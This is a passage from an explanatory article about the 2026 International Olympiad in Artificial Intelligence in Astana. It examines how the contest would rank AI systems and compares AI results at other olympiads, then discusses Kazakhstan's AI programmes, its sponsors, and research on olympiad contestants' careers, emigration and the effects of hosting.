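According to the June timetable, IOAI would invite submissions from the wider community on 10 August and accept them for three weeks. A committee, the jury and the Board would then have up to a week each to prepare, review and approve the technical report. The awards and the report would therefore come at about 21 September. IOAI also promised to publish the tasks and data within six weeks of the competition, or by about 19 September.

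The later page gave a slightly slower schedule for medals. Organisations would have a few weeks to hand over their records, and the jury would announce the winners within four weeks of receiving them. If the organisations took three weeks, the announcement would be due around the end of September.

In early December the IOAI homepage advertised the Singapore olympiad and photographs from Astana but did not mention the AI contest. No laboratory seems to have publicized a score either, though one could have appeared on Kaggle or a company's website without attracting much notice.

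The number of systems that took part is uncertain. Before registration closed, IOAI wrote that several major AI laboratories had expressed interest, but the form for doing so was not binding. The Times of Central Asia described the contest on 5 August, between the two sessions, without naming any entrants.

The silence has several possible explanations. The jury may be running late with a new and laborious procedure, too few systems may have entered for a meaningful ranking, or the large laboratories may have stayed away. The laboratories may have had less to gain than at other olympiads, because the June rules allowed only IOAI to compare the systems with the students. A company could not expect to advertise that its system had beaten all but five of the contestants, the kind of result that had made headlines elsewhere.

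### What the scores would measure

IOAI planned to normalise the scores on each task relative to the best AI entry, then rank the systems by percentile. It would publish the percentiles but not the underlying scores, so readers could see how a system ranked against the others but not how good its solutions were.

Suppose three AI systems score 30, 27 and 15 points on a task where the best student scores 80. If normalising means scaling the scores so that the top AI score becomes 100, the systems get 100, 90 and 50. They would get the same normalised scores if they had scored 90, 81 and 45, even though the best system would then have beaten the best student instead of trailing by 50 points.

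A system's normalised score can also rise because a rival fails. In the first example, the system with 15 points gets a normalised score of 50. If the two better systems crashed and submitted nothing, it would get 100 for the same 15 points.

Percentiles pose another problem because they depend on who else enters. The table shows the percentiles of one system that always scores 60, where a percentile is the share of other entries it beats.

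| Field | Other entries it beats | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Four rivals, scoring 90, 80, 50 and 40 | 2 of 4 | 50 |
| Its owner also enters a small model, scoring 20 | 3 of 5 | 60 |
| Four beginners also enter, scoring 10 each | 7 of 9 | 78 |

The owner raised the system's percentile by ten points by entering a weaker model, without improving the system itself. The extra entry would be free for a sponsor and cost anyone else 25,000 euros. A company is unlikely to enter a weak model just for this, but it might well want to test a small model beside its large one, which would have the same effect.

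IOAI said it ranked AI systems separately from the students to preserve "the integrity and independence" of the student competition. That concern was reasonable, because teenagers who have trained for a year should not have to share their closing ceremony with a product announcement. After the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, noted reports that AI companies had sought faster validation of their results during the event.

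But the IOAI rules go further and state that "AI models will never overshadow human capabilities, resilience and ingenuity". This is a hope, and the contest cannot test it because the relevant scores are hidden.

IOAI could keep the awards separate and still publish, some weeks later, the best AI score on each task beside the best and median student scores. Researchers already make such comparisons in informatics. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares language models with human olympiad contestants.

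Once IOAI releases the tasks, outsiders can run their own systems on them, and IOAI hopes the problems will become a "living benchmark". But such a benchmark becomes less useful as solutions spread online and later models learn from them, so a high score in 2027 may partly reflect memory. The tasks were certainly new to everyone only during the two sessions in August.

### Computing power, hidden names and the jury

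Every submitted program ran on one GPU, but the system that wrote it could use any amount of hardware. If training a model for one of the tasks takes ten minutes, a student with one GPU can try at most 36 versions in six hours. A laboratory with 1,000 GPUs could try 36,000 in the same time and submit only the most promising.

More computing power also improves a system's reasoning, because the system can explore many solutions at once and choose among them. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* to reach gold level in informatics with models anyone can download. When systems have unequal computing budgets, their ranking therefore partly reflects those budgets.

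As a remedy, IOAI expected organisations to publish how long their systems took, how many tokens they used and what the run cost in dollars, so that readers could see how much work a model can do and at what price. If one system won for $20,000 and another came close for $50, most users would care more about the second. In the ranking, though, cost would only break ties on quality. A fixed budget would have made the contest fairer but might have excluded the largest systems, whose limits IOAI also wanted to explore.

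Organisations learned their percentiles privately and then had 48 hours to decide whether to appear under their own name or a pseudonym. They could not withdraw, which was sensible because it kept every result in the ranking. But well-known names would probably appear near the top and pseudonyms below, and the public could not tell which companies had done poorly.

If an organisation could also choose separately whether to put its name on each of its systems, it could name only the best one. In a large field of equally good systems, where luck decides the order, a single entry would finish on average at the 50th percentile and the best of three at the 75th.

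To earn a medal, an organisation had to give the jury the execution traces of both sessions. A trace is a timestamped log of everything the model received and produced, including its calls to other software and the results of its code. It should reveal any correction a person typed in during a session. But the log comes from the organisation's own computers, so the jury has to trust that it is complete. Running the system again would be a useful but inconclusive check on a public model, since a six-hour run can go differently each time.

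Traces may contain trade secrets, so IOAI let only the jury members assigned to verification see them. Each competing organisation could nominate one person to the AI contest's jury, subject to approval. Nominees could ask questions and propose decisions, but only the Scientific Committee and the Board could make binding decisions. IOAI did not specify whether a nominee could be assigned to check a competitor's trace. Excluding nominees from that work would be an easy improvement.

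### AI systems at other contests

Results from other olympiads suggest that good systems would have done well in Astana. Models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for gold, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that OpenAI's model had two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools or internet access. A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported full marks for their models at the 2026 IMO, according to Al-Bilad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يتفوق في أولمبياد الرياضيات الدولي لأول مرة* (2026).

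Progress in informatics was just as fast. At the 2025 informatics olympiad (IOI), an OpenAI system competed in an online AI track under the students' limits of five hours and 50 submissions. It finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. That put it at the 98th percentile, up from the 49th a year earlier. These percentiles compare the system with people, which the planned IOAI percentiles would not do.

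The best student at the 2026 IOI, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 points, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The six tasks were worth 600 points in total. By late October, two models had scored 100 per cent on Vals AI's informatics benchmark, while the weakest of the 47 listed, Mercury 2.5, had scored 2.44 per cent. The result of a contest for AI systems therefore depends heavily on which ones enter.

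It is unclear whether the IOI held an AI contest in 2026. IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026) show that its president wanted a more formal contest than the 2025 one, but that the committee had not yet agreed. The committee set up a working group and planned to add Ali Sharifi-Zarchi, who also chairs IOAI's Scientific Committee. IOAI was working out how to include AI systems at about the same time.

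AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests for adults, had an OpenAI system compete directly against its human finalists in 2026. The system solved all five problems in the algorithm contest and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. It needed about three hours for one problem and longer for another, which it solved after several failed attempts, and a six-hour IOAI session demands the same persistence.

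An IOAI problem still differs from most of these, because success is a matter of degree and each attempt takes time to run. AtCoder's heuristics contest is more similar, because its contestants also keep improving a score that has no obvious maximum. An OpenAI system came second there in 2025 after working alone for ten hours. It led early, but a human contestant overtook it.

### Set problems and open research

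Every IOAI task comes with data and a scoring method, and a good solution is known to exist because the Scientific Committee has already written one. A published syllabus covers the methods. A researcher often has none of this and may spend months finding out that an idea doesn't work.

An IOAI contestant, by contrast, can do well by choosing the right existing methods and adapting them. A high score in the AI Models Track would therefore be good evidence that a system can do much of a machine-learning engineer's everyday work, but much weaker evidence that it can invent new methods.

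## What Kazakhstan hoped to gain and what research on olympiads shows

At the opening ceremony in Astana, President Tokayev spoke about Kazakhstan's future as much as about the contest. In his 2025 address to the nation, he had set the goal of making the country a fully digital state within three years. He told the audience that he had declared 2026 the Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence to serve that goal, and that the new constitution, in force since 1 July, committed the country to development through innovation. Kazpravda.kz reported that he also cited Kazakhstan's rank of 24th among 193 countries in the United Nations' E-Government Development Index. That index rates online public services, telecommunications and education, so a high rank is weak evidence of strength in AI research.

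Tokayev then added, "But this is only the beginning of all processes." The Times of Central Asia took this as an acknowledgement that the country was at an early stage, but the line followed a list of achievements, so he may equally have been promising more of them. He had been blunter at an earlier meeting on AI. According to Tengrinews' *No time to relax*, he called progress on his instructions about infrastructure, legislation, data collection and the first uses of AI "unsatisfactory".

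Kazakhstan has an economic motive because it depends mainly on fossil fuels, minerals and other raw materials, and Tokayev has called adopting AI a "matter of national survival", as The Independent's *How a giant 'disco ball' could turn Kazakhstan into an unlikely AI superpower* reports.

In the published extracts of his speech, Tokayev hoped that the olympiad would strengthen the international community of young AI researchers, and that ideas from it might one day help medicine, education and the environment. The extracts do not include a promise of any particular benefit to Kazakhstan from hosting. The city government went further, writing on Astana.kz that hosting strengthened Astana's position as an international hub for science, technology and education. DKNews.kz described hosting as a chance to display the country's digital infrastructure and to let local students compete against the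 world's best without travelling. Hosting saved the team its flights, but the gain for local students was small because Kazakhstan had eight contestants in Astana, the same number as in Beijing.

### The programmes around the olympiad

The government's AI programmes are far larger than the olympiad. Alem.ai, where the robotics final took place, is also a centre for training, research and start-ups. When the centre launched, Euronews (2025) reported that Kazakhstan aimed to create 100 new start-ups a year and had a supercomputer capable of about two quintillion operations per second. In *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev visited the International Artificial Intelligence Center Alem.ai*, the Government of Kazakhstan describes several of the other programmes in the table.

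| Programme | For whom | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alem.ai | Researchers, students and start-ups | Open since October 2025 |
| AI-Sana | 650,000 university students, from undergraduates to doctoral students | Launched; number trained so far unclear |
| Tomorrow School | Adults, free of charge | Founded in 2024; branches launched in 14 regions |
| TUMO Astana | Teenagers aged 12 to 18 | Launched; offers 11 technical and creative subjects |
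| AI Research University | University students, at Alem.ai | Teaching planned from 1 September 2026; opening unconfirmed |

Astana Hub reported that 1,300 children had already started courses at Alem.ai, probably with TUMO. The government also wants to teach AI skills to a million people within five years, including civil servants and company employees, according to The Astana Times' *Hosting Global AI Olympiad, Kazakhstan Looks Beyond Competition* (2026).

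AI-Sana's target is roughly the size of the country's university population, so the programme can give most students only a basic course. That might teach a future accountant to use AI tools sensibly, but it will not by itself produce people who can design new models. The research university is better suited to training them. Its students are supposed to have access to the national computing cloud and to AlemLLM, a Kazakh language model.

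None of these programmes depended on hosting the olympiad. Alem.ai opened five months before the Board chose Astana, and Tomorrow School is older. The olympiad gave the government an audience for work already under way. Astana was also due to host the Games of the Future, a tournament combining physical sport and video games, from 29 July to 9 August, overlapping with the olympiad. If foreign interest in Kazakhstan's technology sector rose afterwards, it would be hard to tell which event had caused it.

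### How Kazakhstan finds and trains its team

The 2025 national contest, AI Olymp, closely resembled IOAI. According to El.kz's *Astana hosts 1st ever Republican Olympiad on AI among schoolchildren* (2025), its 40 finalists, from grades 9 to 12, competed in two five-hour rounds and heard lectures by AI specialists, and half won medals. The contest supplied students for the national team's training camps, and Mussin called it the beginning of systematic work with young talent.

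To choose the 2026 team, the federation first held an online round. It then invited the 40 best students to Astana for two days of practical problems, DKNews.kz reported. An online round lets pupils in distant towns take part without paying to travel. The final was no larger than the year before, but its size mainly reflects how many students the organisers invited, so the number of online entrants would be a better measure of interest.

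The federation trains the team with outside help, now from Kaspi.kz and in 2025 from Astana Hub, the team's general partner that year.

Schools matter at least as much. Five of the eight medallists in Astana attended Nazarbayev Intellectual Schools, a network of selective state-funded schools, and three of those five came from the same school in the southern city of Taraz. A strong teacher or a good club there might explain the cluster. But selective schools admit pupils by examination, so their medals reflect whom they admit as well as how well they teach. Medals from a few such schools are also poor evidence of how well ordinary schools teach AI.

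The medallists were also due to receive cash prizes. Время reports 6.5 million tenge for a gold medal, 4.3 million for a silver and 2.2 million for a bronze, or about $13,700, $9,100 and $4,600 at the exchange rate of early August. The eight students' prizes total 30.4 million tenge, about $64,000. Their mentors were to receive 2 million tenge each. Kaspi.kz and Freedom Holding supported the payments, so they were not funded entirely by the public.

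### What the sponsors wanted

Kaspi.kz says it wants future employees and a larger technology sector. According to Время, whose article reads much like company publicity, the company supports young programmers because Kazakhstan needs engineers and researchers to build products such as Kasper, its AI assistant. Kaspi.kz's chief executive, Lomtadze, spoke of helping young people who keep learning and set an example to others. Mussin called corporate support a responsibility to society and said it would lead to new start-ups.

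Anuar Aimoldin, a member of IOAI's Scientific Committee, said the olympiad gives companies a chance to appear "on the radar" of the world's strongest talents and to contribute to AI. Astana Hub presented the event as part of Kazakhstan's commitment to digital education and talented young people.

The local and global sponsors may want different things. A Kazakh medallist hired by Kaspi.kz will probably stay in the country, while one hired by a foreign trading firm or laboratory may well leave. Both offers may be excellent for the student, but a government that wants a domestic AI industry has more reason to care which one the student accepts.

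### What becomes of olympiad contestants

IOAI's first contestants competed in 2024, so nobody can yet study their careers. The best evidence comes from mathematics. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people whose last International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was between 1981 and 2000. They matched the contestants' names to databases of doctorates and mathematical publications. Every contestant had had at least 15 years to build a record. Because the study covers all contestants from those years, it includes medallists who never became mathematicians, whom a study starting from famous mathematicians would miss.

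About 22 per cent of the contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics. Among contestants from the same country and year, each additional point out of 42 was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate and 2.6 per cent more publications. Points on the hardest problems were the best predictor of later achievement.

The gap was widest for the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Among people with mathematics doctorates, IMO gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win one as graduates of the ten leading programmes. But the comparison includes only 145 gold medallists, so a few exceptional people have a large effect on it.

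Agarwal and Gaule then asked whether contestants with the same score did equally well wherever they came from. In simplified form, they estimated

outcome = β₁ × score + β₂ × country's income group + effect of the olympiad year + error.

β₂ measures the difference between contestants from poorer countries and contestants from high-income countries who got the same score in the same year. The table gives the results. For low-income countries, Agarwal and Gaule reported gaps of 34 per cent in publications and 56 per cent in citations. They analysed both as logarithms, and converting their coefficients exactly gives 29 and 43 per cent.

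| Income group in 2000 | Chance of a maths doctorate | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 points lower | 29% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Lower-middle | 10 points lower | 18% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Upper-middle | 4 points lower | 8% fewer | 16% fewer |

Kazakhstan was a lower-middle-income country in 2000 and has since moved into a higher income group, so the smallest gap is probably the closest guide to its present situation. Medallists from upper-middle-income countries were eight percentage points more likely than those from rich countries to work in academic fields outside mathematics, so some of the apparent loss may reflect medallists moving to other subjects.

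The reason for the gap is uncertain. Poorer countries tend to have weaker universities, and their graduates may need a well-paid job sooner. Contestants from these countries may also train harder for the olympiad, in which case an equal score would not mean equal ability. If weak universities are the main cause, Kazakhstan would gain more from improving what happens to contestants after the olympiad than from winning more medals.

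These results show that olympiads are good at identifying people who will do well in research, but not whether the contests also make them better. Agarwal and Gaule tested the effect of the medal itself by comparing contestants just above and just below the medal thresholds, who had almost the same scores. They found no sign that a higher medal made a doctorate more likely. But both groups had gone through the training and the contest, so the comparison cannot show how much either one helped.

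### From mathematics to AI

A later study, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), gives a better idea of how far the results apply outside mathematics. It matched past participants in five olympiads with the winners of 126 major scientific prizes awarded between 2010 and 2023. Former contestants made up 5 per cent of the winners, but those from the mathematics olympiad won 82 per cent of the group's prizes.

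Informatics is the closest of the five subjects to AI. Gold medallists in informatics were about 17 times as likely to win a major prize as people with a first degree from one of ten leading universities, and gold medallists in mathematics were about 70 times as likely. Biology medallists won no major prizes. These differences are too large to assume that an AI olympiad predicts research success as well as the mathematics olympiad does.

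The economists also traced the top 100 scorers from each olympiad in 2000. In mathematics, 65 per cent had earned a doctorate, against 46 per cent in informatics. Many good programmers go straight into companies, where they may do important work without publishing it, so the lower figure does not mean that the informatics contestants achieved less. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang mention three members of OpenAI's founding team who had been olympiad contestants, and Vitalik Buterin, an informatics medallist who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

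A study of IOAI contestants should therefore count companies founded, software written and jobs in AI laboratories as well as doctorates and prizes. Researchers could not start before 2041 if they gave the Astana contestants the 15 years that Agarwal and Gaule allowed. By then AI may do so much of the research that the careers of earlier mathematicians are a poor guide to those of the contestants.

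### Medallists who leave

Zhaslan Madiyev, the minister responsible for AI, said at the 2025 national contest that the government's task was to create conditions for the students' potential "to develop in Kazakhstan". Research on mathematics contestants suggests that this will be difficult. Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021), in *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, asked 610 mostly recent IMO participants from 76 countries where they would have liked to take their first degree and where they actually went. The table gives the answers of those from developing countries.

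| Place of study | Wanted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 25% |
| United Kingdom | 15% | 6% |
| Other foreign country | 8% | 18% |
| Home country | 11% | 51% |

Only one in nine wanted to study in their home country, but about half did. Money was a large part of the reason, since 56 per cent of participants from developing countries called financial help very or extremely important in their choice of university. The survey may exaggerate the wish to leave, because national organisers distributed it and former contestants chose whether to answer. But the preference is too strong for this bias to explain all of it.

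Students who want to become researchers may be right to move abroad. Among 2,200 medallists from 1981 to 2000, those who moved to the United States produced about five times as much citation-weighted mathematics as those who stayed home, even after the economists allowed for olympiad scores. In the version published in 2023, they attributed most of the difference to academics being more productive in the United States, and a smaller part to emigrants being more likely to enter academia.

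The true effect of moving is probably smaller. American universities choose whom to admit, so the emigrants may have been more able or determined than their scores suggest. The economists also found current jobs for only 55 per cent of the medallists and assumed that the rest had stayed in their home countries. People who are hard to trace online have probably published little, so this assumption makes those who stayed look less productive than they were.

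A medal can help a Kazakh student get into a foreign university, so the contest may speed up the departures that Madiyev wants to prevent. Kazakhstan can still benefit from people who leave, because some return, start companies at home or work with former classmates, but it cannot count every medallist as a gain for its own AI industry.

Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues suggested that other countries could attract talent by copying three features of American success: open borders, full scholarships and a highly ranked university. They named Singapore, the next host of IOAI, and the United Arab Emirates, which Astana replaced as host, among the possible future centres. The planned university at Alem.ai might be a start on the third feature for Kazakhstan, but a new institution needs years to earn a reputation. Scholarships would be quicker, and the survey suggests they would matter more to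 students with an offer from a better-known university abroad.

### What hosting does for the host

There is little research on the effects of hosting an academic contest. Hong and Li (2024), in *Host Favoritism and Talent Selection*, examined China's national olympiads in five subjects from 2003 to 2021, with a different province hosting each contest. Provinces won about twice as many gold medals, or around 2.5 more, in years when they hosted.

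Much of that gain came from larger teams, since hosts could send about 55 per cent more students. Each student's chance of gold was also about 21 per cent higher. Together, these differences would produce roughly 87 per cent more golds, which is most of the observed increase. IOAI does not allow its host a larger team.

Hong and Li suspected that cheating explained host students' higher success rate. Host students did better in laboratory experiments, which local staff had to prepare in advance, but not in the theoretical papers. In chemistry, the advantage almost disappeared after the organisers removed the experiment in 2020. Comparisons with nearby provinces gave little support to the idea that students did better because they felt more comfortable close to home.

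Nothing suggests that anyone leaked tasks in Astana. Kazakhstan won fewer golds at home than in Beijing, in a larger field. Even so, the Chinese results are a good argument for IOAI to limit how many local staff see the tasks early.

More important for the government's hopes, Hong and Li found that the host provinces' medal advantage ended with the event. If building laboratories, training staff or inspiring pupils had made a province permanently stronger, some of the gain should have lasted. But provinces with an established olympiad tradition may have had little left to learn, whereas Kazakhstan was hosting an olympiad in a new subject. Medal counts also do not measure whether a host gains investment, foreign contacts or a better reputation.

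In a call for hosts published by IOI, the president of the informatics olympiad described the shortage of bids for its 2026 edition as "becoming serious". He recalled that hosting in Australia in 2013 had been a lot of work but immensely rewarding. More governments would presumably compete to host if the benefits were large and obvious. They may hesitate because they know they will have to pay for the event but can't easily measure what they gain from it.

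### Elite contests and ordinary schools

Kazakh criticism of spending on the olympiad is hard to find, and critics would have little evidence to use without published accounts. The nearest example is about AI policy more generally. In July 2025 Yerbol Absalyamov, who heads the Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence (ISSAI) at Nazarbayev University in Astana, asked how the government would distribute and manage its new supercomputers. He called for clear rules on access, more trust in local specialists and more effort to keep young talent, according to ISSAI (2025). His questions also apply to the olympiad's legacy, because a medallist who wants to do research in Kazakhstan will need access to those machines.

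The Astana Times reported a similar view among experts, who thought that long-term success would depend less on attracting talent than on retaining it and turning research into products. Mussin told the news agency Kazinform that deep knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology remained as important as programming and AI, which is a useful warning against moving every gifted pupil into one fashionable subject.

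The broader objection to elite contests is that they direct money and good teachers to pupils who already have both. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, who favour olympiads, concede that some gifted students dislike competition and that others never hear of the contests or cannot afford to enter. Women have made up less than 10 per cent of IMO participants. Preparation also takes time from other studies. The broader objection applies to Kazakhstan's cash prizes too, because they reward a few students and mentors who have already succeeded.

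Supporters can reply that an olympiad encourages schools to teach AI. A pupil's medal may persuade a head teacher to start a club, which can then use the syllabus and past tasks. There is some evidence for this kind of effect. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang cite research on Brazil's mathematics olympiad for state schools, in which an honourable mention raised the confidence of winners and their schoolmates. But that olympiad is a national competition with about 18 million entrants, and a country can run such a competition without hosting an international one.

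Evidence from Germany also supports offering a wide choice of contests. In *What If I Had Participated?*, Tschisgale and Neumann (2026) used data on 282 entrants to the German Physics Olympiad to predict who would pass its first round, then applied the model to 1,103 pupils who had not entered. It identified 43 who would probably have passed. About three-quarters of them had already entered another selective science contest, most often in mathematics, and only 11 had entered none.

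The real number may be higher, because Tschisgale and Neumann counted only pupils for whom the model gave a confident prediction. They also studied only academic-track schools, in a country with many well-organised contests. Pupils often enter olympiads because a teacher persuades them, but a Kazakh village school may have no teacher who knows that an AI olympiad exists. A trained teacher and a free online round would probably help such a school more than a ceremony in Astana.

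Even with good data, it will be difficult to tell whether the olympiad has brought AI into more Kazakh schools, because AI teaching would probably have grown anyway. Tokayev has separately ordered schools to adopt AI faster, Tengrinews reports in *Tokayev instructed to accelerate the introduction of AI into the educational process*. The federation could still publish how many pupils entered its online round each year and which schools they attended. A jump in 2027 in entries from schools that had never taken part would support the case for hosting, especially if neighbouring countries with similar school policies saw no such jump.
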